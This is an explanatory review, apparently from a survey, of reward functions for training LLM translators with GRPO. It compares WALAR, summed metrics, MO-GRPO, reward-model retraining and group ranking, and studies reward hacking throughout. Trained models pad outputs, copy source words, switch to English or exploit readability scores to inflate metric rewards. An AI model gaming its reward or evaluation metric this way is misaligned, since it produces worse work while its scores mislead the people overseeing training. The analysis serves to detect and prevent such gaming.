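WALAR combines MetricX-24 with a language test and a score for how well the words of the source and the output correspond:

r(x, y) = −25 if y is in the wrong language,

r(x, y) = MetricX(x, y) + 20 × F1(x, y′) otherwise.

Here MetricX is the negated score, F1 is the word-alignment score, and y′ is the output with any passages in another language removed.

The gate works like the language test in RAFT+, but with a finite penalty. According to *MetricX-24 (XXL)*, Google's documentation for the released metric, the software limits scores to between 0 and 25. The negated score therefore cannot fall below −25, and the alignment bonus can only raise it. Even the worst translation in the right language gets a reward at least as high as any translation in the wrong language.

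Word alignment tries to match the words of the source with the words of the output. BGE-M3, a multilingual network, turns every word into a vector that depends on the word's context. The method compares each source word with all the output words and converts the similarities into shares that add up to 1. It then does the same from each output word to all the source words. A pair counts as aligned if its share exceeds 0.001 in both directions.

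Let a be the number of aligned pairs, m the number of source words and n the number of output words. Precision is a/n, which falls when the output contains extra words. Recall is a/m, which falls when the output leaves source words untranslated. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2a/(m + n).

Suppose a source sentence has ten words, and the policy produces the three translations below, all in the right language. The numbers are invented, except −2.05, which is the score of the padded gymnastics translation.

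| Output | Words | Aligned pairs | MetricX, negated | F1 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete translation | 10 | 9 | −3.00 | 0.90 | 15.0 |
| Padded translation | 16 | 9 | −2.05 | 0.69 | 11.8 |
| Shortened translation | 6 | 6 | −2.50 | 0.75 | 12.5 |

On MetricX alone, the padded translation ranks first and the complete one ranks last. With the alignment bonus, the complete translation ranks first, because the padded one contains seven words with no counterpart in the source and the shortened one leaves four source words uncovered.

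The weight of 20 makes alignment a large part of the reward. Adding a single unaligned word to the complete translation lowers its bonus from 18 to about 17.1, a drop nearly as large as the penalty for a minor MQM error. A weight of about 4.6 would have been enough to put the complete translation ahead of the padded one.

Without masking, a model could raise its alignment score by copying words from the source, since a word aligns very well with itself. Liu and colleagues found that this could produce outputs that mixed two languages, and that GlotLID alone often failed to detect the mixture. They therefore added MaskLID, which finds passages in another language. WALAR removes these passages before calculating the alignment score.

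If a model translates seven words of a ten-word sentence and copies the other three, all ten may align, giving an F1 of 1 and a bonus of 20. Masking the copied words leaves seven output words and seven aligned pairs, so F1 falls to 14/17, or about 0.82, and the bonus falls to 16.5. Copying the three words then gives no larger bonus than leaving them out.

The formula may reward repeated translations. If the complete translation in the table appeared twice, each source word could align with both copies. That would give 18 pairs and 20 output words, for an F1 of 36/30, or 1.2, which is above the intended maximum. MetricX might still penalise the duplicate, and the larger models did not produce such outputs. But Liu and colleagues report no test of the repaired reward on the 0.5-billion-parameter model, where the fault had occurred.

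### Which part of the reward helped?

Liu and colleagues trained LLaMAX with each version of the reward and compared the results on FLORES-101, which contains the same sentences in 101 languages. They tested translation from and into seven languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian, Swahili and Turkish. For this evaluation, they ran xCOMET with references and gave outputs in the wrong language its lowest possible score.

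| Reward | spBLEU, from the seven | xCOMET, from the seven | spBLEU, into the seven | xCOMET, into the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 15.73 | 65.73 | 18.81 | 69.46 |
| MetricX-24 alone | 1.47 | 0.01 | 3.27 | 0.13 |
| MetricX-24 and language gate | 12.38 | 70.84 | 13.71 | 72.95 |
| WALAR | 18.11 | 70.25 | 20.87 | 72.43 |

Using MetricX-24 alone as the reward destroyed the model's ability to translate, and adding the language gate prevented this. With the gate, xCOMET rose above its starting level, but spBLEU fell by three to five points. Only the full WALAR reward improved both scores.

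The gate without word alignment scored about half a point higher than WALAR on xCOMET, although the paper's text describes WALAR as the best on both metrics. The higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the gate's translations were better, because Liu and colleagues attribute the low spBLEU scores to over-translation, and xCOMET may penalise added content too lightly, as MetricX does. A researcher who looked only at xCOMET could easily have concluded that the gate was sufficient.

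The output lengths partly support this account. Outputs averaged 79 tokens with the gate alone and 65 with WALAR, close to the references' 62. But LLaMAX averaged 83 before training, so the gate-only run did not make outputs longer on average. It may have replaced a few extremely long outputs with many slightly padded ones, or kept the original model's excess length while changing the wording. Either would be consistent with these averages.

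The starting model, LLaMAX, already added content in one of the paper's examples. The source was a Chinese passage about a medical trial that had used the drug ZMapp as a baseline for three other treatments. LLaMAX's Swahili translation added a sentence about what scientists could learn from the comparison. The WALAR-trained model left this sentence out, and the xCOMET score rose from 65.5 to 93.8.

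Liu and colleagues also varied the weight of the alignment score. With a weight of 0, only MetricX and the gate remain. These are the averages on the validation set:

| Alignment weight | spBLEU | MetricX, negated | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.88 | −4.38 | 73.58 |
| 5 | 18.32 | −4.82 | 73.99 |
| 10 | 19.21 | −5.17 | 73.44 |
| 15 | 19.55 | −5.15 | 72.85 |
| 20 | 19.71 | −5.27 | 72.53 |
| 25 | 16.66 | −5.35 | 71.09 |

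A word-alignment weight of 5 produced about 80 per cent of the spBLEU gain from a weight of 20, and the highest xCOMET score. Between 5 and 20, spBLEU rose slowly while both learned metrics tended to decline. At 25, all three metrics were worse than at 20, although spBLEU was still well above its level without word alignment.

Liu and colleagues chose 20 because it had the highest spBLEU score. They argue that a fixed rule for matching text is more reliable than a neural network in languages with little training data, and that training against MetricX may inflate the scores of learned metrics. Both arguments are reasonable, but spBLEU, like BLEU, tends to give higher scores to outputs that keep the source's sentence structure. Word alignment also encourages the output to follow the source closely, so both measures may reward literal translation.

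### How good were the resulting translations?

All three models improved on average over 1,414 language directions. The table gives each score before and after WALAR, with the same penalty for wrong-language output.

| Model | spBLEU | MetricX, negated | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.75 → 14.25 | −11.79 → −10.42 | 54.06 → 57.90 |
| TranslateGemma-4B | 16.01 → 16.97 | −8.32 → −6.75 | 63.16 → 66.14 |
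| LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca | 17.27 → 19.49 | −7.42 → −5.40 | 64.97 → 71.34 |

The largest gains were in directions where the models had been weak. LLaMAX's spBLEU score rose from 12.2 to 18.0 for translation into Turkish and from 13.2 to 17.2 for translation into Swahili. The share of its Swahili outputs that GlotLID identified as Swahili rose from 83 per cent to nearly 100. Translation into English changed little, and Qwen3-8B lost 0.6 spBLEU points there, although its xCOMET score rose.

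WALAR made LLaMAX better than the other LLMs in the comparison, but not clearly better than older translation networks. NLLB-200-1.3B, which has about a sixth as many parameters, scored 24.3 on spBLEU, almost five points more than the WALAR-trained LLaMAX. Their xCOMET scores were nearly equal, at 71.2 and 71.3. WALAR trains without any translations, which is useful where none exist.

Because MetricX was the reward, Liu and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash, an LLM from Google, score LLaMAX's translations from 0 to 100. They gave Gemini the source, the reference and the translation, and outputs in the wrong language automatically got 0. The average score rose from 57.25 before WALAR training to 67.03 after it. The instructions to Gemini describe a score of 66 as a good translation with only minor problems, but an average of 67 can include many bad translations.

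Most of this 9.8-point gain seems to have come from improvements in outputs that were already in the right language. WALAR reduced the share of wrong-language outputs by 3.2 percentage points. Even if all of those outputs' scores had risen from 0 to 100, the average would have risen by only about 3.2 points, assuming the same share applied to the translations that Gemini judged.

Native speakers compared translations from the original LLaMAX and the WALAR-trained model in two language directions. They saw each pair in random order and chose the better translation or called it a tie.

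| Direction | WALAR better | Tie | Original better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani to Portuguese | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| English to Kannada | 51% | 39% | 10% |

Excluding ties, WALAR won 64 per cent of the Portuguese comparisons and 84 per cent of the Kannada ones. This is good evidence that the whole method improved translation in these two directions. The annotators did not rate a model trained with the gate but without word alignment, so the case for word alignment depends on spBLEU and output length.

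WALAR also improved translation into languages that were not among its training targets, as Direct Quality Optimization had for Latvian. This improvement, too, probably came from what the model had already learned.

In another of the paper's examples, training corrected a serious error. In the English sentence, formal studies found ZMapp less effective at preventing death than hoped. The original LLaMAX's Chinese translation was that the studies found a lower death rate than expected, which nearly reverses the meaning. The WALAR-trained version translates this finding correctly but omits "in the field" from earlier in the sentence, so the alignment score doesn't prevent every omission.

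### When a good translation doesn't align

Good translations often depart from the word-by-word correspondence that word alignment assumes. A translator may replace an idiom with a plain verb, combine two phrases, or leave out a word that would sound unnatural in the target language.

For example, the English sentence "He kicked the bucket" means that he died. "Er ist gestorben" is a correct German translation, while "Er trat gegen den Eimer" describes someone actually kicking a bucket. All four English words align with words in the literal version, which has five words, so its F1 is 8/9 and its bonus is 17.8. If only "he" and "kicked" align with words in the correct version, its F1 is 4/7 and its bonus is 11.4. To offset the difference, MetricX would have to penalise the literal version by at least 6.3 points more than the correct one, which is more than the penalty for a major error.

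The real gap might be smaller because BGE-M3's vectors depend on context, so "bucket" could also align with "gestorben" (died). That would raise the correct version's bonus to 17.1, only 0.6 below the literal one's. This depends on how well BGE-M3 represents the idiom, and it probably does so least reliably in the languages WALAR is meant to help.

A penalty that affects all the outputs in a GRPO group equally cancels out, which reduces the effect of differences between languages. Turkish, for example, often expresses in one word what takes several in English, so even an excellent Turkish translation may get a low F1, but the part of that penalty shared by the whole group doesn't affect training. Candidates that contain more of the source's words as separate words still have an advantage, even where a more compact version would be better. Languages written without spaces are a more basic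 obstacle because the method needs word boundaries. Liu and colleagues excluded them as target languages, except for Chinese, which they divided into words with a separate tool.

One of their French examples may show the effect. The Chinese source describes Ring as a start-up company. The original LLaMAX translated this as "l'entreprise" (the company), omitting "start-up". After WALAR training, the model produced "cette entreprise débutante", which includes the missing idea but is less natural than the usual French term, "start-up". A single phrase can't establish a pattern, and the more literal translation here is also more complete.

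Liu and colleagues did not test idioms or free translation separately. Their training data was news, and FLORES-101 consists of informational text, where literal translation usually does little harm. Dialogue and fiction would be a harder test. The decline in the learned metrics at higher alignment weights could mean that the translations became too literal or that the model was exploiting those metrics less. Either way, a lower weight would reduce the risk of overly literal translation. With a weight of 5, the literal version's lead in the bucket example would shrink from 6.3 points to 1.6.

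## Is it safer to combine several rewards?

A second reward helps only if it gives low scores to the faults the first one overrates. The word-alignment bonus that Liu and colleagues added to MetricX-24 did this for invented content. But adding more metrics of the same kind can't fix an error they all share, because if every metric scores a faulty output above a good translation, any weighted sum with positive weights does too.

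Several research groups have paired a learned metric with BLEU because BLEU gives very low scores to output in the wrong language, which learned metrics often overrate.

### BLEU, COMETKiwi or their sum

Feng and colleagues ran the same GRPO training with three rewards: BLEU, COMETKiwi and the sum of the two. They started from the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter base versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and used 13,130 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They scaled BLEU to run from 0 to 1, like COMETKiwi, and weighted the two equally in the sum. Outputs in the required format earned an extra point, and all others got a fixed reward of −3.

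The table shows how the 7-billion-parameter model scored on English-to-Chinese test data from WMT 2024. xCOMET was not part of any reward.

| Reward | BLEU | COMETKiwi | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 |
| BLEU | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 |
| COMETKiwi | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 |
| BLEU + COMETKiwi | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 |

Training on BLEU alone raised BLEU by nine points but barely changed the learned metrics, COMETKiwi and xCOMET. Training on COMETKiwi alone produced the best scores on both learned metrics, but BLEU fell by eight points. Training on the sum of the two rewards kept all of the BLEU gain and about 70 per cent of the gains on the learned metrics.

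For Chinese to English, the summed reward looked better still. The model trained on it scored 86.17 on xCOMET and 23.98 on BLEU, compared with 86.07 and 16.62 for COMETKiwi alone. Training on BLEU alone lowered xCOMET from 84.99 to 82.12.

Training on COMETKiwi alone doesn't always lower BLEU. It raised the smaller model's English-to-Chinese BLEU score from 15.90 to 24.32, close to the larger model's score after training. The reward seems to have moved both models towards a similar degree of overlap with the references, which raised the weaker model's score and lowered the stronger one's.

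### Rewording or reward hacking?

Feng and colleagues attribute the drop in BLEU to a change of style. In their account, BLEU training encourages literal translation, while COMETKiwi training encourages translations that keep the meaning but use different words from the reference. Their best evidence is that xCOMET rose by 9.5 points although the model never trained on it. However, xCOMET and COMETKiwi are closely related, so a fault that raises one score may well raise the other.

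Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Translation with Thought*, reach the opposite conclusion. They trained the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 with GRPO on 20,000 sentence pairs from fields such as law, medicine, film subtitles and web fiction. When they used only a learned metric as the reward, the reward stayed high while BLEU fell rapidly. They conclude that the model had learned to write vague paraphrases or copy words from the source.

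Their argument rests on the two curves diverging, but harmless rewording would also make them diverge. The translations themselves would be better evidence. English words left in a Chinese translation are easy to count because the two languages use different scripts, and human raters could check whether a paraphrase had lost a name, number or technical term.

Both accounts may be partly right, since the two experiments used different kinds of text. Legal and medical writing relies on fixed expressions, and a translator who replaces one with a loose paraphrase has usually made a mistake. News translators have more freedom to reword. Still, the Chinese-to-English results suggest that much of the BLEU drop was avoidable, because adding BLEU to the reward restored the overlap with the references without lowering xCOMET. This doesn't show that the freer translations were wrong.

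Ye and colleagues' remedy was also to add rewards together, using BLEU and the reference-based COMET. Both scores then rose during training. But because BLEU was part of the reward, its rise was not independent evidence of quality, and it could no longer serve as a useful warning sign.

A sum with BLEU also can't tell a good free translation from a bad one. Suppose a model produces these three outputs for an English sentence that it should translate into Chinese (the scores are invented):

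| Output | COMETKiwi | BLEU | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, close to the reference | 0.72 | 0.40 | 1.12 |
| Chinese, better but freely worded | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| English paraphrase of the source | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

COMETKiwi alone would rank the English paraphrase first. The summed reward ranks it last, so BLEU is in effect acting as a language-identification filter. But the better translation now scores 0.24 lower than the more literal one. An actual language-identification filter would remove the English output without penalising free wording or needing a reference translation.

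### When one reward varies more than the other

A sum of rewards can also fail because the rewards vary by different amounts. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) show in *MO-GRPO* that GRPO mainly optimises whichever reward varies most between the outputs in a group.

Ordinary GRPO adds up the rewards and then standardises the total. If one reward is nearly the same for every output, it has little effect on which output has the highest total. For a very large group, the correlation between reward i and the advantage A is

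Corr(R_i, A) = (σ_i² + X_i) / (σ σ_i),

where σ_i is the standard deviation of reward i, σ is the standard deviation of the total, and X_i is the sum of reward i's covariances with the other rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated, X_i is 0 and the formula simplifies to σ_i/σ.

If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their sum has a standard deviation of √(1 + 25), or about 5.10. The advantage therefore has a correlation of 0.20 with the first reward and 0.98 with the second. The first reward would have little effect on training, even though both have the same weight.

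Multi-Objective GRPO (MO-GRPO) standardises each reward separately before adding them:

A_MO = Σ_i (R_i − mean(R_i)) / std(R_i).

In the example, both rewards now have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with the advantage. Multiplying either reward by 100 would not change these correlations.

Ichihara and colleagues tested combined rewards on translation, using BLEURT and a readability score. Readability formulas measure how easy a text is to read, not whether it translates the source. The readability score also varied more than BLEURT during training in the Japanese experiment, so GRPO strongly favored outputs that raised it.

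In one example of translation into Japanese, the source sentence was about how technology has changed people's lives, with many now working from home. After ordinary GRPO, a small Llama model produced a shortened version in English. This scored 0.99 on the Japanese readability formula, presumably because it contained no difficult Japanese words, and 0.57 on BLEURT. The MO-GRPO model's Japanese translation scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 on BLEURT, so the English sentence had the higher total, 1.56 to 1.09.

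Standardising each reward separately would not reverse this ranking by itself. If these two outputs formed a group of two, each would be one standard deviation above the mean on one reward and one below it on the other. Both advantages would be 0, so training would favour neither output. MO-GRPO stops readability from dominating, but readability remains a poor measure of translation quality.

The English-to-Chinese experiment used the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a multilingual readability score. Ichihara and colleagues repeated it with a heavy penalty for any output that a language detector identified as non-Chinese. The win rates come from GPT-4o-mini's comparisons with the original model's translations.

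| Training | Non-Chinese output | Win rate | Non-Chinese output, with penalty | Win rate, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 50.0% | 14.7% | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

Without the penalty, GRPO increased the share of non-Chinese output from 14.7 to 68.7 per cent, while MO-GRPO reduced it to 5.6 per cent. But ordinary GRPO with the penalty had about the same win rate as MO-GRPO without it, and produced less output in the wrong language. Combining MO-GRPO with the penalty worked slightly better than either alone.

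The balance between the rewards also depends on the number of samples. In the Japanese experiment with another model, increasing the group from two outputs to six raised GRPO's readability score from 0.77 to 0.87 but lowered its BLEURT score from 0.67 to 0.64. MO-GRPO's scores hardly changed. More samples probably gave GRPO more chances to find very simple outputs.

When a group's BLEURT scores are almost identical, MO-GRPO divides by their tiny standard deviation, which gives random differences the same influence as real differences in readability. Ichihara and colleagues also prevented reward hacking by scaling each reward with a fixed mean and standard deviation from earlier data. This would avoid magnifying random differences, but they warn that the statistics differ between kinds of text, which can make training unstable. MO-GRPO also gives every reward equal influence, which is a poor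 choice if one is much less reliable than the others.

The same analysis may explain Feng and colleagues' results for English to Chinese, where the sum achieved BLEU's full gain but only part of COMETKiwi's. A small change in wording can change a sentence's BLEU score a lot, so BLEU probably varied more within groups than COMETKiwi did. Feng and colleagues did not report the standard deviations, so this is a guess.

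### Two rewards that ignore the output language

BLEU can't be computed without reference translations. In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) used a reward that is the unweighted average of two scores, one from COMETKiwi and one from LaBSE, a network that represents sentences from many languages as vectors in a shared space. The LaBSE score is the cosine similarity between the source and output vectors, which measures how closely they point in the same direction.

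The case for averaging COMETKiwi and LaBSE is that they make partly different errors. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.53 across 5,060 translations. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues prepared six translations of each test sentence, from good to bad, and measured how closely the scores matched that order. For Yoruba, which COMETKiwi handles relatively poorly, the correlation was 0.81 with COMETKiwi alone, 0.94 with LaBSE alone and 0.93 with the average. Averaging therefore avoided most of the loss from using COMETKiwi alone.

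However, neither component checks whether the output is in the target language. A word-for-word copy of the source would have a perfect LaBSE similarity of 1, so adding LaBSE does not prevent source copying and may encourage it.

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues trained NLLB with GRPO on about 1,000 English sentences, using a separate set of small added weights for each of 13 target languages. chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words, rose in every language. With the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the gains ranged from 0.12 points for Yoruba to 5.03 for Traditional Chinese. The model therefore did not switch languages on a large scale, which would have lowered chrF++.

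Native speakers' judgements support only the largest gain. Annotators compared 50 pairs of translations in each of four languages without knowing which model had produced each translation. For Traditional Chinese, they preferred the trained 600-million-parameter model in 68 per cent of cases and the original in 8 per cent. For Turkish, Bengali and Polish, where chrF++ had risen by two points or less, they showed no significant preference. With so few pairs, the test could easily have missed a small improvement.

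Garcia-Estrada and colleagues conclude that gains tend to be largest where the model starts out weakest, but their figures for the larger model don't support this. Traditional Chinese had the lowest starting score and the largest gain, but it is a special case because the original NLLB often confuses it with Simplified Chinese. Among the other 12 languages, those with higher starting scores tended to gain more (correlation 0.67). Swahili, which had the highest starting score, gained 2.30 points. Scores in different scripts are hard to compare, so this pattern is also weak evidence.

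Results for two languages show the limits of the averaged reward. For Yoruba, COMET fell slightly even as chrF++ rose by 0.12, and Garcia-Estrada and colleagues suspect reward hacking. The averaged reward had ranked a prepared set of Yoruba translations well, but training produces translations outside that set. In a longer run of 10,000 steps, Tibetan chrF++ collapsed to below 2. The candidates in each group had come to receive almost the same reward, so dividing by the standard deviation turned tiny differences into large updates. Adding a second reward doesn't prevent this when both rewards give all the candidates nearly the same score.

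### What released translation models combine

Companies that release translation models often use broader mixtures. In *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025), the Chinese company Tencent describes a 7-billion-parameter model that translates between 33 languages. After supervised fine-tuning, Tencent trained it with GRPO on a reward with four parts:

- xCOMET's score for the translation
- a quality score from DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose LLM
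- a terminology score, which uses word alignment to find important words and measures how many of those in the reference also appear in the output
- a penalty for repeated text.

Tencent added the terminology score because xCOMET mostly measures overall similarity in meaning and may overlook a wrong technical term. It added the repetition penalty after seeing models repeat themselves late in training, which could make a run collapse. Unlike another learned metric, a rule that detects repetition can't share xCOMET's errors.

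Tencent also trained a second model, Hunyuan-MT-Chimera-7B, to merge six translations of the same text into one. Its reward combines xCOMET, the DeepSeek score and the repetition penalty, but omits the terminology part. On FLORES-200, its xCOMET scores were on average 2.3 per cent higher than those of the model that supplies the six translations.

Since xCOMET was part of the reward, its scores probably overstate the quality of both models' translations. The table compares Hunyuan-MT-7B with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose LLM. The minority languages are Kazakh, Uyghur, Mongolian and Tibetan, paired with Mandarin.

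| Test set | Model | xCOMET | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended WMT 2024 set | Hunyuan-MT-7B | 0.859 | 0.806 |
| Extended WMT 2024 set | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.825 | 0.788 |
| Mandarin and minority languages | Hunyuan-MT-7B | 0.608 | 0.416 |
| Mandarin and minority languages | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.581 | 0.542 |

Hunyuan-MT compares favourably on both metrics on the WMT set. On the minority languages, it scores higher than all 17 outside systems in Tencent's comparison on xCOMET, but lower than ten of them on COMETKiwi. We would expect this pattern if training had exploited xCOMET's errors. But Tencent also gave the model human-annotated data for these language pairs, which could have produced a real improvement, and both metrics may be unreliable in languages with so few human ratings. Deciding between these explanations would require judgments from people who speak the languages.

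Tencent changed the reward for the next version. According to *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025), an LLM scores each translation on separate criteria, including accuracy, consistency of terms and style, and cultural appropriateness. GRPO then uses the combined score. This addresses some errors that a single quality score can miss, such as an omitted clause in a fluent translation. However, the LLM judges all the criteria, so its errors could affect several of them at once.

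Google's TranslateGemma combines signals at a later stage, by adding up advantages instead of rewards. Seed-X, another 7-billion-parameter translation model, instead relies on a reward model trained on preferences, as *GRRM* describes it. Such models usually follow the Bradley–Terry formula. If translations i and j have rewards r_i and r_j, the probability that i is the better one is

e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)).

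If two translations had rewards of 2 and 1, the first would have a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit a set of pairs in which one translation is marked as better. The reward can then reflect whatever distinguished the better translations in the data, but it may become unreliable when the policy changes, as Li and colleagues found with subtitles.

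### Retraining the reward model

Li and colleagues responded by developing RIVAL, which keeps retraining the reward model as the policy changes. In each round, the reward model first learns to score translations from a stronger source, such as GPT-4o, above those from the current policy. GRPO then trains the policy against the updated reward model. If the policy has started to invent content, the next reward model can learn to penalise this, because the new training pairs contain examples of it. Li and colleagues also include some outputs from earlier rounds so that the reward model still penalises older faults.

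GPT-4o rated Chinese-to-English subtitle translations for accuracy, completeness, coherence and style. The average rating was 3.13 before training and 3.46 after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Under RIVAL, it was 3.26 after the first round, 3.68 after the second and 3.53 after the third. Retraining therefore helped at first but did not prevent a later decline. COMETKiwi scores rose from 66.27 to 66.49 in the third round, so they would not have revealed the decline.

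GPT-4o gave these ratings, but it also supplied the translations that the reward model learned to prefer. A policy that only became better at imitating GPT-4o's style would probably get higher ratings too.

To make training more stable, Li and colleagues also trained the reward model to predict BLEU. It learned this from data with reference translations and could then estimate BLEU without them. The table shows the results on WMT data after three rounds.

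| Training | BLEU, English to Chinese | COMETKiwi, English to Chinese | BLEU, Chinese to English | COMETKiwi, Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.50 | 65.41 | 25.60 | 68.61 |
| SFT | 38.77 | 71.39 | 32.22 | 71.88 |
| RIVAL, preferences only | 30.14 | 71.91 | 26.73 | 73.28 |
| RIVAL, with predicted BLEU | 39.39 | 72.60 | 33.42 | 73.61 |

Rewarding predicted BLEU raised the actual BLEU score by nine points for English to Chinese and by almost seven for Chinese to English. COMETKiwi, which was not part of the reward, also rose slightly in both directions. This is further evidence that a model can improve on learned metrics without moving away from the references' wording.

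The gains did not extend to other languages. After training on English and Chinese with predicted BLEU, the model's English-to-German COMETKiwi score fell from 71.53 to 68.74. Supervised fine-tuning lowered it further, to 67.88.

### Scoring alone or side by side

An LLM can also judge translations during training, and using the model being trained as the judge avoids running a second LLM. SSR-Zero (2025) has the model score its own translations and adds COMET's scores to the reward. But a model that misunderstands an idiom when translating will probably misunderstand it again when scoring the result. COMET may catch some of these errors because it has access to a reference translation.

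*GRRM* tested the resulting model, SSR-X-Zero-7B, against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose LLM of the same size and family. For English to Chinese, SSR-X-Zero-7B scored 66.12 on BLEURT and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 59.92. A DeepSeek judge gave them average scores of 83.8 and 80.5, respectively. Self-scoring with COMET can evidently produce a good translator, but this comparison doesn't show how much the self-scores contributed.

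*GRRM* identifies another weakness in LLM judges that score one translation at a time. These judges often give the maximum score to several translations of different quality, which can leave GRPO without a learning signal.

The proposed alternative is a Group Relative Reward Model (GRRM), which reads the source and all the candidates together, writes a comparison, ranks them and then assigns scores. To build it, the researchers first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on Gemini 2.5 Pro's rankings of two to four candidates for each of about 18,800 Chinese and English sources. They then used reinforcement learning to increase the share of candidate pairs the model ordered correctly.

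Gemini was much more accurate when it ranked translations together. On several external test sets, most of them with human ratings, it ordered 70 per cent of pairs correctly this way, compared with 56 per cent when it scored translations separately. The much smaller GRRM reached 64 per cent, and COMETKiwi-XXL 60 per cent.

The gap was widest on a set of difficult sentences with idioms, slang and technical terms. Each test paired an expert's translation with a weaker model's. COMETKiwi-XXL picked the expert's in 47 per cent of cases, hardly better than random scoring at 45 per cent, while GRRM picked it in 74 per cent. The test assumes that the expert's version is always better, which is safer for idioms than for ordinary sentences, where machine translations sometimes beat the references.

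The researchers then used several rewards to train the same translation model with GRPO. The table shows average scores from an LLM judge, gpt-oss-120b, which had access to the reference translations. The last column covers seven other languages, all European.

| Reward | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven others |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
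| BLEURT | 88.2 | 85.5 | 82.0 |
| COMETKiwi | 88.8 | 84.5 | 75.4 |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 |
| LLM scoring one translation at a time | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 |
| GRRM | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |

All the rewards look similar for Chinese-to-English translation. For translation out of English, the LLM that scored each translation separately caused a collapse, because the policy learned to answer in English whatever language the user requested. The Bradley–Terry model led to the same fault, though its scores stayed close to the starting level. Tests of translation into English alone would not have revealed the problem, because English is the correct output language in those tests.

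GRRM was trained on the same Chinese and English data as these two reward models, so broader language coverage can't explain why it did better. The reason is probably that it compares candidates directly. A fluent English sentence may look fine by itself, but next to three Chinese candidates it is plainly in the wrong language. If all the candidates are in English, this advantage disappears, and GRRM will still rank one of them first. *GRRM* acknowledges that relative ranking can reward the best translation in a uniformly poor group. A language-identification gate would catch groups that are entirely in the wrong language, and it might also have kept the other two rewards from failing.

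The results also depend on the evaluator. BLEURT gives the model trained on BLEURT a higher score than the one trained with GRRM (66.6 against 64.7 for the seven languages), while the LLM judge ranks the GRRM model higher. Neither evaluator is neutral, because BLEURT was one model's reward and GRRM learned from an LLM's rankings, so it may share preferences with other LLMs. The difference between the two models is also small compared with the damage from the two failed rewards, which showed up in both the BLEURT scores and the LLM judge's results.

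GRRM is slower than a metric such as COMETKiwi because it writes out its comparison before giving any scores. For ordinary text, a reference-based metric appears from the table to achieve most of the same improvement in less time. The extra time is easier to justify for idioms and slang. On the difficult English-to-Chinese sentences, training with GRRM raised the judge's average score from 74.3 to 84.4, compared with 81.9 for BLEURT and 79.4 for COMETKiwi.

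## Does reasoning before translating help, or is it gamed too?

Reasoning models are LLMs that write out intermediate steps before they answer. The steps help a great deal in mathematics and programming, so researchers have tried them in translation too. Researchers typically prompt the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its translation inside another. A program then checks the tags and sends only the translation to the metric.

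The reasoning has to come before the translation. An LLM generates each token based on the ones before it, so reasoning written afterward could only explain the translation. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026), which covers legal texts, gives this as the reason for checking the format.

A format reward teaches the model to use the tags. In MT-R1-Zero, Feng and colleagues add 1 to the metric score if the format is correct and give a fixed −3 if it is not. A translation with a COMETKiwi score of 0.70 gets 1.70, but the same translation with a missing tag gets −3. Even the worst translation in the correct format gets about 1. This gap makes the model learn the format early. Like a harsh language gate, it also shrinks the differences between the other outputs in a group until format errors become rare.

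### Nearly the same scores without reasoning

Feng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in three ways on the same sentence pairs:

| Training | COMETKiwi, English to Chinese | xCOMET, English to Chinese | COMETKiwi, Chinese to English | xCOMET, Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 67.25 | 74.29 | 69.29 | 84.80 |
| Reinforcement learning without reasoning | 69.62 | 76.03 | 70.78 | 86.26 |
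| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 69.43 | 76.36 | 70.81 | 86.17 |

Both kinds of reinforcement learning beat SFT, and reasoning made almost no difference. Much of the improvement also came in the first 400 steps, before the model's reasoning had grown much longer.

The paper is inconsistent about the reward, however. According to its text, both reinforcement learning runs used COMETKiwi, but the scores with reasoning are identical to those of the model trained on BLEU plus COMETKiwi. The model that reasoned and trained on COMETKiwi alone scored 72.07 for English to Chinese. If the run without reasoning also used COMETKiwi alone, reasoning added about 2.5 points. More likely, both runs used the sum of BLEU and COMETKiwi, because their BLEU scores on a set of literary sentences were 28.42 and 28.44, whereas the two rewards had led to very different BLEU scores on news.

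Models that had already learned to reason didn't benefit much either. Rajaee, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, tested four of them on translation from English into nine languages, with reasoning switched on and off. All four had higher average xCOMET scores with it off. The gap was only 0.3 points for Claude 4 Opus but 3.8 for DeepSeek-R1. Zebaze, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation*, found that reasoning made little difference for Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) found that forcing models to keep reasoning after they would have stopped made their translations worse.

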